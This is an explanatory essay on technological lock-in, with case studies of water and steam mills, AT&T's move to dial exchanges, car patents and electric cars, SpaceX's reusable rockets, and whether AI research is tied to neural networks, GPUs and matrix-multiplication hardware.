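Counties with poor rivers started with less milling, but their milling then grew faster. New steam mills accounted for most of this growth and drove many of the older mills out of business. After 1870 the counties with better rivers began to catch up, though the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

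The old mills were only part of the obstacle to steam. Most of them closed quickly, and only 2 percent of the mills working in 1880 had existed in 1850. But small newcomers kept choosing water because it was cheap to run on a small scale. Some grew to a size at which steam would have been better, but by then they had paid for a dam and a wheel. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in, and it can happen even when every owner foresees it.

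To measure the barrier, they built a model in which mills open, grow, shrink, close and choose their power source while anticipating cheaper steam, and adjusted it until its results matched the census. They estimated the barrier at about two months of a mill's revenue. The model also assumes that mills charge a fifth more than the cost of each extra unit, which leaves two months' revenue a year for fixed costs and profit. Changing to steam therefore cost a mill about as much as a year's margin over its running costs.

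Money already sunk in waterworks made up about 93 percent of the barrier to switching from water power. Retrofitting, trouble with borrowing and force of habit together made up the rest, which was only 1.4 percent of a year's sales. This split assumes that an owner could recover nothing from the old works, which is plausible for a dam or a millpond. The size of the barrier is less certain, because the model treats a mill's particular reasons for preferring water as temporary. A mill on an unusually good waterfall had a permanent reason, and the model would count some of that advantage as a cost of switching.

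Hornbeck and colleagues then ran the model with different barriers. If changing had cost nothing, 30 percent of mills would have used steam by 1854. If only new mills could have chosen steam, mills would have reached that share in 1877. Actual adoption was about halfway between these extremes, closer to the second at first and to the first later on. *Gaining Steam* (2024), NBER's summary of the first version, which it also issued, says that without barriers mills would have reached 30 percent more than two decades earlier than they did. On the 2025 estimates, that overstates the delay, because it compares adoption without barriers to the case in which no mill could ever change, not to actual adoption.

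### Whether the mills' delay was wasteful

An owner with a working waterwheel had the same good reason to keep it as a Lancashire mill owner with a working Watt engine. The delay in switching to steam was wasteful only if the owner's choice affected other people. Hornbeck and colleagues argue that it did, because a steam mill was more productive where more of its neighbours used steam. Most mills bought their equipment from local makers, many of whom also did repairs, and experience with engines built up locally. An owner deciding whether to switch had no reason to count the benefit to neighbouring steam mills.

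They estimate the cost of this by imagining that someone in 1850 buys waterworks worth 1 percent of the mills' output and scraps them, leaving the owners free to choose again. The mill owners gain 0.5 percent of output and their customers gain 11.4 percent through lower prices, for a net gain of about 11 percent after the cost of the purchase. Because the owners gain less than the waterworks cost, even a well-organised millers' association would not have paid for the scheme.

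Most of the customers' gain comes from extra mills that open because steam has become more productive. If the number of new mills stays the same, the gain to customers falls to between 1 and 2 percent of output. Without the benefit to neighbours, the scheme loses money, because it destroys waterwheels that were worth keeping. The estimate of 11 percent is therefore much less certain than the estimate of the barrier.

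The benefit to neighbours also has the least direct evidence of any part of the study. Hornbeck and colleagues infer it from the growth of total mill revenue in counties with poor rivers, because a model without this benefit predicts only half as much extra growth as the census shows. This assumes that these counties would otherwise have grown like the rest. The study controls for coal, markets and terrain, the obvious alternative explanations. But if settlers who needed flour and timber were moving to such counties for some other reason, the estimated benefit would include growth that steam did not cause.

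The imaginary purchase has only a temporary effect on the mills' choices. It doubles the share using steam at once, but within 15 years the share is back where it would have been. Arthur's model has two possible end points, and early events decide between them. The milling industry had one, and sunk costs mainly determined how long it took to get there. (They also lowered the final share somewhat. The share using steam settles six percentage points lower if no water mill can ever change.)

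The same barrier might hardly have mattered for another kind of invention. In the model, a new technology with high fixed costs takes 16 years to approach its final share of the market. One with low fixed costs takes one year, even though existing firms face the same cost of switching, because small new firms choose it from the start and never have to switch. An industry is slow to change when the old design is expensive to abandon and also cheaper for new firms to adopt.

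### Telephone operators at AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had none of the small mill's difficulties because it had access to capital, made its own equipment and owned the exchanges where it would install any improvement. It still took most of a century to replace its operators with machines.

At a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators on Santa Catalina Island, California, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives one explanation for the thirty years between Strowger's invention and AT&T's first dial service, and another for the sixty years AT&T then took to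 replace its local operators.

AT&T tested mechanical switches in the early 1900s and found no real saving and no better service. The switches did not match operators on speed and errors until about 1917. But several independent companies were already using Strowger's system, and in 1904 AT&T's engineers went to study it in five cities, including Chicago and Dayton. So some companies found the switch good enough to use fifteen years before AT&T offered dial service.

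Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of AT&T's delay to how many other activities depended on operators. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who did not know the number, and dealt with emergencies. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around them. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, which was impossible on a dial with only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to rewire or rebuild exchanges, hire mechanics, replace handsets, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new rates.

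Their model shows how such connections can deter a company from adopting a good machine. Suppose one activity, such as billing, costs 1 per call. Automating switching saves 0.1, automating billing saves another 0.1, and using the same method for both, whether people or machines, saves 0.15. If people do both, automating only one therefore raises the total cost by 0.05 per call, while automating both lowers it by 0.2.

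| Switching | Billing | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 0.85 |
| Automatic | By hand | 0.90 |
| Automatic | Automatic | 0.65 |

Automating only the switching makes calls more expensive, but automating both activities makes them much cheaper. Similarly, a bigger engine alone shakes a wooden aircraft apart. The telephone company can stop using the old system by changing everything together, but it then has to buy a new machine for every activity. That is worthwhile only if the machines save enough or the company handles enough calls.

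After 1919 the size of each local market mattered more. An exchange with 2,000 telephones has about 2 million possible connections, while one with 200,000 has about 20 billion, which is 10,000 times as many connections for 100 times as many telephones. If the operators' work grows in proportion to possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, automation saves 100 times as much per subscriber in the larger exchange. AT&T had good reason to leave Catalina, with about 2,000 residents, until last.

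To test this, they searched newspapers for announcements of the day each place changed to dial, since residents needed to know when to start using their new telephones. They reviewed over 26,000 newspaper pages, added a company list of larger cities and identified 688 cities that had changed by April 1940. By then, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly changed, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of the next 400 and 7 percent of the rest. A city with twice the population was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to have changed. Cities where young women were hard to hire showed no detectable difference.

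They also used individual census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone workers in smaller cities before and after the change with those in cities that had not yet changed. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and the number of electricians also fell. The number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose, and each manager supervised fewer people. Exchanges had therefore reorganised their work, as the interdependence explanation predicts.

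The comparison assumes that the cities that changed would otherwise have followed the same course as the others. This is doubtful because AT&T chose the order and tended to pick places where its demand for operators was growing quickly. The bias probably makes the fall in operators look too small, though, since their number in these cities would have kept rising without dial.

A bigger weakness is that these data show what happened to an exchange after AT&T had solved the problems of redesign, but the main claim, that interdependence delayed the solution, concerns the years before 1919. The evidence for those years comes from one company's records, including a 1937 internal history, and cannot separate the time AT&T spent adapting its business from the time it spent waiting for a better switch.

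AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have given it less reason to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulators let it raise its rates to cover new equipment, which should have encouraged it to automate. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competing companies would have done.

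### Clean and dirty car patents

The studies of mills and telephone exchanges cover choices between existing designs. Patents give some evidence about the other way a technology can get stuck, in which engineers neglect a design and it never improves. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied whether companies that had worked on petrol and diesel engines kept doing so because of their own past work.

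The researchers collected patents that the same inventors had taken out in Europe, Japan and the United States, since few people pay for all three unless the invention is valuable. The data cover 1978 to 2005 and contain 18,652 "dirty" patents, on internal combustion engines, and 6,419 "clean" ones, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. The patents belonged to 2,427 companies and 996 individuals. Some dirty patents cover ways to make engines burn less fuel, and the researchers also analysed these "grey" patents separately.

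Their equation for a company's clean patents in a given year has roughly this form:

expected clean patents = *h* × *P*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *D*ᶜ × (other inventors' clean and dirty patents)

Here *h* is the company's usual level of patenting, *P* is the price of fuel, and *K* and *D* are the clean and dirty patents it accumulated in earlier years. The exponents measure how strongly each factor affects patenting. A second equation does the same for dirty patents. A company's past work influences the direction of its future work if *K* raises clean patenting more than dirty patenting and *D* raises dirty patenting more than clean patenting.

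Aghion and colleagues found that companies with many clean patents went on to file more clean ones, and that the same was true of dirty patents. A company was also more likely to work on clean technology if its inventors lived in countries where others were doing so, wherever its headquarters were.

In their theory, a company's past work affects the profit from further work in two opposite ways. A company that is good at petrol engines sells more petrol cars, so each further improvement earns more. But it has already made the easy improvements, so the next one adds less. The first effect is larger when buyers readily switch between types of car, because a small advantage then brings in many more sales. The pattern in the patents may therefore come from the size of a company's market as well as from what its engineers know.

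When fuel cost more, companies filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, which worked against the pattern. To measure this effect, the researchers used the fact that governments tax fuel differently and companies sell in different places. A rise in American fuel tax matters more to General Motors than to Toyota, which sells relatively more of its cars in Japan. The researchers estimated how exposed each company was to each country from where it had filed patents in the past, then compared companies facing different prices in the same year.

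The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on past work. No single carmaker sets a country's fuel tax, and the same tax change affects some companies much more than others. Past patents are the company's own choice. The equation allows for lasting differences between companies, such as one that has always made pistons. Its weakest assumption is that nothing else changing over time drives both old and new patents. A company that decided in 1995 to build a hybrid car might file hybrid patents for ten years, and its earlier filings would then predict its later ones even if they did not cause them.

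### How a tax could change the direction of research

Aghion and colleagues carried their equations forward in simulations to find how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. This treats the pattern as something that governments can break, at a price that depends on how strongly old patents lead to new ones. A simplified version of their equations shows why. Let *R* be the ratio of accumulated clean patents to dirty ones, and let the ratio among new patents be *A* × *R*ᵉ, where *A* rises with the price of fuel and *e* measures the pull of the past. If *e* is below 1, the ratio settles where *R* equals *A* × *R*ᵉ, which gives

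*R* = *A*^(1/(1 − *e*))

The patents in the data have a ratio of 6,419 to 18,652, or 0.34. Suppose this was the resting point at the fuel prices of the time. For the ratio to reach 1, *A* would have to rise by 70 percent if *e* were 0.5, but by only 24 percent if *e* were 0.8. (These values of *e* are illustrations, not estimates.) A strong pull from the past makes a lasting tax more powerful, because each clean patent leads to more clean patents, but it also slows the change. If companies renew about a fifth of their accumulated patents each year, the ratio covers half the distance in about 7 years when *e* is 0.5 and about 17 years when it is 0.8.

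In this version, when *e* is below 1, the ratio drifts back to where it started after the tax ends, as the mills drifted back to water in the model of the imaginary purchase. When *e* is above 1, a temporary tax is sufficient if it gets clean technology far enough ahead, because its lead then grows on its own. Finding that past patents matter shows only that *e* is above zero, so research may be slow to change direction without being locked in.

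Aghion and colleagues give a separate reason why governments might act, drawing on a 2012 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Companies do not pay for the damage that exhaust gases do, so they put too much research into dirty engines, and that past research then leads them to keep doing so. The later market for electric cars is a partial check on how long the effect lasted.

### Sunk cost, interdependence and accumulated knowledge

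| | Mills | Telephone exchanges | Car patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What held the old design in place | Money sunk in waterworks | Other activities built around the operator | Past research in the company and nearby |
| Who escaped most easily | New mills | Probably companies with less built around operators | Companies with clean patents already |
| What brought the change | New mills opening and cheaper engines | Redesign of the whole system, then growth of local markets | Higher fuel prices |
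| Weakest assumption | Counties with poor rivers would otherwise have grown like the rest | Company records show why the first thirty years passed | No changing plan drives both old and new patents |

Sunk cost is the easiest of the three causes to measure. Taken alone, it is also the least harmful, because its effect ends when the equipment wears out or the firm closes. In the mills, the harm came from sunk cost combined with a benefit to neighbours that no owner took into account.

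Interdependence between parts does not end when one of them wears out. A replacement part in AT&T's system had to fit the others, much as new track has to fit the old trains. But AT&T owned the whole system and received most of the savings, so it had a strong reason to solve the problem. Where the connected parts belong to different firms, as with Britain's coal wagons, nobody is in that position, so AT&T's delay is probably a mild version of the problem.

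Accumulated knowledge can outlast both equipment and companies, because inventors learn from other inventors near them. A new car company has no old equipment to replace, but if it hires engineers in a country where everyone works on petrol engines, it is likely to work on them too. Something similar happened to Lancashire's mill engineers with high-pressure steam.

Established firms also delay new technology for fear of competing with their own products. This hardly arises in the mills, where old and new power made the same flour. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) studied makers of computer hard disks from 1981 to 1998. Established makers were slower than newcomers to introduce new products, although they could do it more cheaply and had a strong reason to get there first. Igami estimates that reluctance to take sales from their existing products explains at least 51 percent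 of the gap. Habit and old equipment would also lead newcomers to move first, so an outside observer could easily have blamed them for the whole delay.

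## Past judgements of lock-in checked against events: electric cars and rockets

From the 1980s, Arthur presented the petrol car as a likely case of lock-in, and in 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson argued that space launch was locked in to the rocket. Enough has happened since to check both judgements. Aghion and colleagues counted car patents only up to 2005, when carmakers sold hardly any electric cars, but by 2025 one new car in four was electric.

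### How steam and electric cars lost

Arthur blamed small accidents for the steam car's defeat. A petrol car won a Chicago race in 1895, which may have encouraged Ransom Olds to develop the petrol car that his firm later made in quantity. Steam remained a serious rival until 1914, when an outbreak of hoof-and-mouth disease closed the horse troughs where drivers refilled their boilers. The Stanley brothers, the best-known makers of steam cars, took about three years to develop a car that needed much less water, and by then it was too late. Cowan repeated the story.

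American makers had dropped steam about ten years before the troughs closed. In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, Foreman-Peck counts 34 firms that entered the American industry with a steam car in 1901 but only 6 in 1904. The great majority of the 21,692 cars that American firms built in 1904 had petrol engines. Some engineers had also solved the water problem. In an American trial in 1902, most steam cars used 80 to 115 gallons of water per 100 miles, but White's steamers used only 6 to 10.

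| | Steam | Electric | Petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars built in the United States, 1900 | 1,681 | 1,575 | 936 |
| Average value of those cars | $682 | $1,822 | $938 |
| American makers entering, 1895–1904 | 133 | 71 | 426 |
| British makers entering | 20 | 20 | 294 |
| French makers entering | 9 | 21 | 292 |
| German makers entering | 2 | 12 | 80 |

Steam had the lead in the United States in 1900, when the Locomobile steam car outsold every petrol model. That lead was not enough to lock in the design, and Americans later switched to petrol cars. Mass production cannot explain the switch, because Ford moved to large batches only in 1908.

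Foreman-Peck attributes the failure of steam cars to the price of fuel. Steam cars burned petrol to boil their water, which wasted much of the heat, but their engines were simple and cheap and needed no gearbox. In the 1902 trial they averaged 8.4 miles to the gallon, compared with 16.1 for petrol cars, so they burned an extra 0.057 gallons a mile. The average American steam car cost $256 less than the average petrol car. With fuel at 12.5 cents a gallon, the extra fuel cancelled that saving after about 36,000 miles, or six years at 6,000 miles a year. In Europe, where fuel cost perhaps twice as much, this took three years. The price of fuel therefore explains well why Europeans avoided steam, but explains less well why Americans gave it up so quickly.

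The rapid improvement of petrol cars probably mattered more. The average speed of finishers in French road races rose from 11.8 to 30.8 miles an hour between June 1895 and March 1900, and only two steam vehicles finished any of the races.

Foreman-Peck also argues that luck was unlikely to produce the same result in four countries. If steam had an even chance in each, it would have lost all four only 6 percent of the time. But with a 30 percent chance in each, like the worse design in the worked example of Arthur's model, it would have lost all four 24 percent of the time. The contests were also not independent, because American firms copied French cars. In 1905 Henry Ford studied a part from a crashed French car, found that it was vanadium steel, and had to bring in an Englishman who knew how to make it.

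French carmakers could buy from steel and component suppliers that had already learned from serving other car firms, which is a form of increasing returns. France had also started early because it had good roads and no laws against cars. The evidence therefore rules out the horse-trough explanation, but it leaves open whether France's early start helped petrol to win.

Electric cars lost for plainer reasons. In the late 1890s they needed recharging every 16 miles, and their heavy batteries wore out within two years. British estimates from 1900 suggested that an electric two-seater cost nearly twice as much to run as a petrol one. Electric cars kept a market in American cities because they were clean and quiet, and the roads outside the cities were too bad for long trips anyway. That market had nearly gone by 1914, according to *Tesla vs. Model T* (Rhodes, 2014). In February of that year,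 the Electric Vehicle Association of America published specifications for a standard charging plug.

### What Cowan and Hultén expected

Petrol cars had dominated for about eighty years when Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, considered how electric cars might return. They stressed that feedback between industries, as well as within the car industry, held petrol in place. Filling stations, for example, make petrol cars more practical and depend on them for business. They listed six possible ways out: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, changes in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. They doubted that a rapid change was coming, but thought regulation might create enough niche markets for electric cars to start reinforcing their own growth and become a visible part of the market.

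They were right that the change would be slow. People bought only about 3 million electric cars in 2020 and more than 20 million in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). In 2025, electric cars made up 97 percent of new cars in Norway, almost 55 percent in China, 28 percent in Europe, just under 10 percent in the United States and under 3 percent in Japan. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Cars that run only on batteries made up 65 percent of the electric cars sold, or about 16 percent of all new cars. In the first half of 2026 the electric share was 24 percent, and the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) forecasts 29 percent for the full year.

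Regulation came first, as Cowan and Hultén expected, but for a long time it achieved little. In 1990 California adopted a rule requiring large carmakers to sell some zero-emission cars by 1998, but it withdrew the early targets in 1996. *Materials research, super batteries, and the technopolitics of electric automobility* (Eisler, 2017) describes how carmakers fought the rule together. The historian David Kirsch has suggested that one of their tactics was to talk up an imaginary super battery. According to *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021), General Motors and Toyota did want the most advanced rechargeable battery of the day, which a firm called Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics. Executives feared that the rule would help Ovonic dominate the new market, so they tried to control the technology as well as adapt it.

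Researchers at the London School of Economics show that in the 2000s carmakers around the world were concentrating on hydrogen fuel cells rather than battery cars. Fuel cells need a completely different supply network. Because the industry shares suppliers and markets across borders, each company and government had to guess what the others would choose. The industry turned to batteries around 2008, after makers of laptops and telephones had spent years improving the lithium-ion battery. Dijk et al. (2016), reviewing 1990 to 2015, still judged the electric-car niche too small to displace petrol. Egan (2026), in *Battery technology takes off as markets adjust*, reports research showing that car batteries then improved much faster than experts and policymakers had anticipated.

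A crisis also came, but only after electric cars had reached a quarter of the world market. The war in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices in 2026, and electric car sales between March and June roughly doubled from a year earlier in Australia, Brazil, India, Korea and Viet Nam, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). Changes in taste are hard to separate from changes in price. The main scientific contribution was probably the evidence on climate change that motivated the emission rules.

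New carmakers have been central to the change, though they are not among the six ways out. The IEA found that companies that mainly make petrol cars have about 98 percent of petrol sales but only about 55 percent of electric sales. Chinese firms, whose production costs are about 35 percent lower than those in advanced economies, have made most of the newcomers' gains. As with American mills, the new technology spread fastest among firms with little invested in the old one.

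Growth in electric car sales still depends on policy in some countries. After the United States ended its tax credits in September 2025, fourth-quarter sales fell 45 percent from a year earlier, though some buyers had bought early to get the credit. New Zealand's sales fell 70 percent in 2024 after it dropped its discount. European sales rose more than 30 percent in 2025, when tighter emission limits took effect. These sudden changes are better evidence for the effect of policy than any long-run trend, because battery technology changes too slowly to explain them.

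### Stephenson's case that rockets were locked in

Stephenson argued in Slate's *Space Stasis* (2011) that orbital rockets exist because of a chain of unlikely events. Nazi Germany spent heavily on the V-2 missile, which was a poor use of money even in war. The United States and the Soviet Union then developed hydrogen bombs, which were destructive enough to make an inaccurate missile worth having. The two countries were on opposite sides of the globe, so their missiles had to fly almost fast enough to reach orbit. Without these events, he thought, people might have looked for a completely different way to launch things into space.

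The first satellites had to be about the size, shape and weight of a hydrogen bomb. Stephenson accepted that this limit faded as engineers enlarged the missiles, and gave more weight to other obstacles. Satellite owners lose a great deal of money when a launch is late or fails, so they want insurance, and insurers look for a track record. Even a perfect new launcher would therefore have no customers. Existing rockets and launch sites were exempt from rules that newcomers had to satisfy. Rocket contractors had also spread their work over as many congressional districts as possible.

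Stephenson added that halving the cost of launch would not make much difference to demand. That is right for expensive payloads. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a review by a NASA engineer, puts the average cost of reaching low orbit between 1970 and 2000 at $18,500 per kilogram, or about $8,400 a pound. Scientific and military payloads often cost $100,000 a pound to build, so halving the launch cost would have cut the total cost of building and launching them by 4 percent. For the cheapest mass-produced satellites, which cost $10,000 a pound to build, it would have cut the total by 23 percent.

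Stephenson compared rocket engineers to climbers who had nearly reached the top of one hill and could see higher ones across a valley. He was describing a local optimum, as in the case of wooden aircraft. He called any game-changing improvement to the rocket "a physical impossibility". Reason's *You Know Who Else Used Rockets?* replied that using the techniques, capital and training one already has may simply be the sensible choice.

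### What Falcon 9 changed

Elon Musk's company SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket eight months before the essay appeared. Jones puts the rocket's launch cost at $2,700 per kilogram, about a seventh of the earlier average. That is the advertised price divided by the largest load the rocket can carry, so most customers pay more per kilogram, but the drop is still large.

Reuse did not cause this drop. SpaceX first landed a booster, the rocket's first stage, in 2015, and by 2018 it had reused boosters only a few times. Jones wrote then that the savings from reuse were still to come. Earlier designers had started from missiles, which are built for performance rather than low cost. Their main customer, the US government, had little incentive to press for lower prices. SpaceX used nine identical engines on the booster and made most parts itself. NASA's cost model predicted that traditional development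 of the rocket would have cost $1,383 million, but SpaceX spent about $443 million.

Reuse then became routine. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports about 650 orbital launches by 31 March 2026, more than 540 of them on boosters that had flown before. In 2025, Falcon 9 flew 165 times and delivered its payload every time, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think reusable rockets are still experimental* (2026). Mogg's *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (2026) reports that one booster has flown 37 times.

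The effect of reuse on cost is less clear. The inflation-adjusted prices NASA pays for launches rose by an average of 2.82 percent a year from 1996 to 2024, more than doubling, and showed no sign of falling after SpaceX began competing in 2016 (Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025)). NASA buys only a few launches a year, with special requirements, so its prices may not reflect the wider market. But Falcon 9's price also rose as reuse matured, according to New Space Economy.

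A seller with no close rival can keep the savings, and SpaceX's accounts suggest that it did. Its launch business lost $657 million in 2025 after spending $3,004 million on research for Starship, its next rocket. Without that research, it would have earned about $2.3 billion on revenue of $4.1 billion. That profit estimate depends on how the company divides its costs between launches and its own satellites.

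Reusing only the booster also limits how far costs can fall. SpaceX does not publish the real figures, but suppose a rocket costs 100, of which the booster is 60, and each refurbishment costs 20. Over ten flights, the average cost per flight is 64, made up of 40 for the parts that SpaceX cannot reuse, 6 for a tenth of the booster and 18 for refurbishment, which is needed nine times. If the fuel for landing reduces the payload by a quarter, the cost per kilogram falls only from 100 to 85. If refurbishment costs 5 instead, it falls to 67, and no number of flights can bring it below 60. Starship is meant to remove this limit by making both stages reusable.

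As with Watt's engine, whether reuse replaced the old design depends on how broadly the design is defined. Falcon 9 is still a two-stage rocket that burns kerosene and oxygen and throws its second stage away. Stephenson was right that the world would keep using rockets and that engineers could get little more energy out of the fuel. But fuel makes up well under 1 percent of the price of a launch, and by measuring progress in efficiency, Stephenson missed the large gains possible in manufacturing and reuse. None of the radical alternatives to the rocket has reached orbit, so whether any of them would be better remains a conjecture.

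Insurance proved a smaller barrier than Stephenson expected. NASA helped pay for SpaceX's early work, and the company had a record of successful flights before it offered used boosters to commercial customers. According to SpaceX's *Case Studies*, an early customer for used boosters was the satellite operator SES, which had first launched a satellite on Falcon 9 in 2013. SpaceX then solved the problem of weak demand by becoming its own largest customer. By March 2026 it had about 9,600 of its own communications satellites in orbit, and that business earned $11.4 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as launches.

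### What ended each standstill

| | Electric cars | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in another industry | Lithium-ion batteries from portable electronics | Ordinary factory methods, new to rocket-making |
| Public policy | Emission rules, subsidies and Chinese industrial policy | NASA development money and contracts |
| Niche market | Too small to matter much until about 2015 | NASA cargo, then SpaceX's own satellites |
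| New entrant | Newcomers with about 45% of electric sales | SpaceX |

Electric cars seem to have needed a good battery to spread widely. California had a rule and a niche market for them in the 1990s, but without a good battery neither led to wide adoption. The battery was not enough on its own, though. In 2025, countries that could all buy the same batteries had electric shares of new car sales ranging from under 3 percent in Japan to 97 percent in Norway. Japanese carmakers had long concentrated on hybrids that do not plug in, and Norway had exempted battery cars from its purchase tax.

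A new entrant, SpaceX, was responsible for most of the reduction in launch costs. Established firms worked with the same physics and had far more experience. In 1996, James Wertz and Wiley Larson, two specialists in launch costs, blamed institutional barriers for the lack of progress and listed remedies including simpler vehicles, fewer parts and industrial production methods. Jones quotes them at length, and SpaceX's methods closely match their list.

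### Lock-in, or an alternative that was not ready?

When a better design eventually wins, lock-in may have delayed it, or it may not have been better until then. The second explanation fits electric cars for most of the twentieth century. A petrol car that covers 12,000 miles a year at 30 miles to the gallon uses $1,400 of petrol at $3.50 a gallon. An electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, at 15 cents each, uses $540 of electricity over the same distance. Ignoring interest, the electric car saves $8,600 over ten years, which pays for a 60-kilowatt-hour battery only if the battery costs less than about $140 per kilowatt-hour. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour around 2010 and fell below $140 in the early 2020s.

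Counting higher petrol prices or the value of cleaner air raises the threshold and makes the date some years earlier, but not as early as 1914 or 1970. Electric cars were not a better choice for buyers in those decades. It is also not obvious that carmakers should have developed a better one. Phone and laptop owners will pay a high price for a small, light battery, so electronics firms could make money from lithium-ion cells while the cells were still far too expensive for cars. With more research, carmakers might have developed a better electric car sooner, but they might also have spent the money on fuel cells, as they did in the 2000s.

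The high price of rockets is a better candidate for a remediable inefficiency. Specialists knew the remedies by 1996, and applying them needed no new physics. Falcon 9 cost $443 million to develop and saved about $15,800 per kilogram, so the savings would have covered the development cost after about 28 tonnes of cargo, little more than one full load. But that calculation uses the costs of the firm that succeeded. Beal Aerospace and Kistler Aerospace tried to build cheaper private rockets in the late 1990s, and both ran out of money or customers before they reached orbit. SpaceX's own first three launches failed. An investor in 1996 who allowed for the risk of such failures would have expected a much smaller gain, though perhaps still enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

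## The comparison with neural networks and the transformer

The batteries that made electric cars practical came from phone and laptop makers. Neural networks have a similar history. Researchers worked out most of the method decades before they could use it, and the chips they needed came from the video game industry.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by numerical connections. Developers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the connections, called parameters, until its answers improve. They use an algorithm called backpropagation to work out each adjustment. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's main operation, attention, compares each word in a passage with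 the others. Chips can do this for all the words at once, which speeds up training, but a passage ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Some AI researchers think their field may be stuck on an early design, and they cite the reactor and the keyboard as precedents. As with the car engine, the answer depends on what counts as the design. AI could be stuck on the transformer, on neural networks in general, or on chips that are good at multiplying matrices, and the evidence is different for each.

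### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than their rivals.

The main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they combined it with the convolutional network, a type suited to images. Most of the field did not accept deep neural networks (those with many layers) as a promising direction until the 2010s. Hooker attributes the delay to the available computers. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through one narrow channel, which was too slow for the matrix multiplication that neural networks require. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but each new version was too expensive without a consumer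 market to spread the cost.

Graphics chips (GPUs) were designed for video games but turned out to be very good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software also favoured the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for the computer to follow. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

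This history is good evidence that a promising idea can lose for decades because it lacks the right tools, but weaker evidence of lock-in. Symbolic AI did not keep neural networks out once cheap GPUs arrived, and without GPUs neural networks were probably not the better choice. They also needed large datasets, which became available only later. Researchers had called for highly parallel computers in the early 1980s, so a government could have paid for better chips sooner, but nobody then could have known how well neural networks would work.

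Hooker's present-day example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which engineers had tuned for matrix multiplication. Hooker does not claim that capsule networks would otherwise have succeeded. The example shows that an unusual design is now expensive to test, and that a good one could look bad in a first trial.

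A new chip could remove that handicap, but Hooker estimates that developing one takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. Chip makers also need a use that will last more than three years, so they design for networks that are already commercially successful.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, took up the argument in 2025 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They call matrix multiplication the "de facto currency of AI", because researchers recast almost any problem as a series of matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on chips and software. When these methods succeed, companies build more chips of the same kind. People don't use other kinds of chip because the software doesn't support them, and developers don't write that software because the chips aren't in use.

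Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the case against worrying. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argues that the methods that make the best use of more computing power eventually win, as neural networks have. If everyone uses the same chips, improvements also help everyone, and ideas compete on more equal terms. But this applies only to ideas that can use matrix multiplication, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can. They suggest making the successful chips more general, as Nvidia did when it made graphics chips programmable.

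### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked in published research for early signs of lock-in. They cite Cowan on reactors and David on the keyboard, and describe light water more confidently than Cowan did as less suitable for civilian use. They worry that a powerful but flawed design will gain momentum, researchers will explore fewer ideas, and society will later regret it.

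They took 1.84 million papers posted online by August 2020, picked out those on AI and used a program to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when the deep learning boom began, and stagnated from 2017. Other methods gave similar results, with some signs of decline.

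Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research when they compared samples of equal size. The result was less clear when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but only 5 of those differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft.

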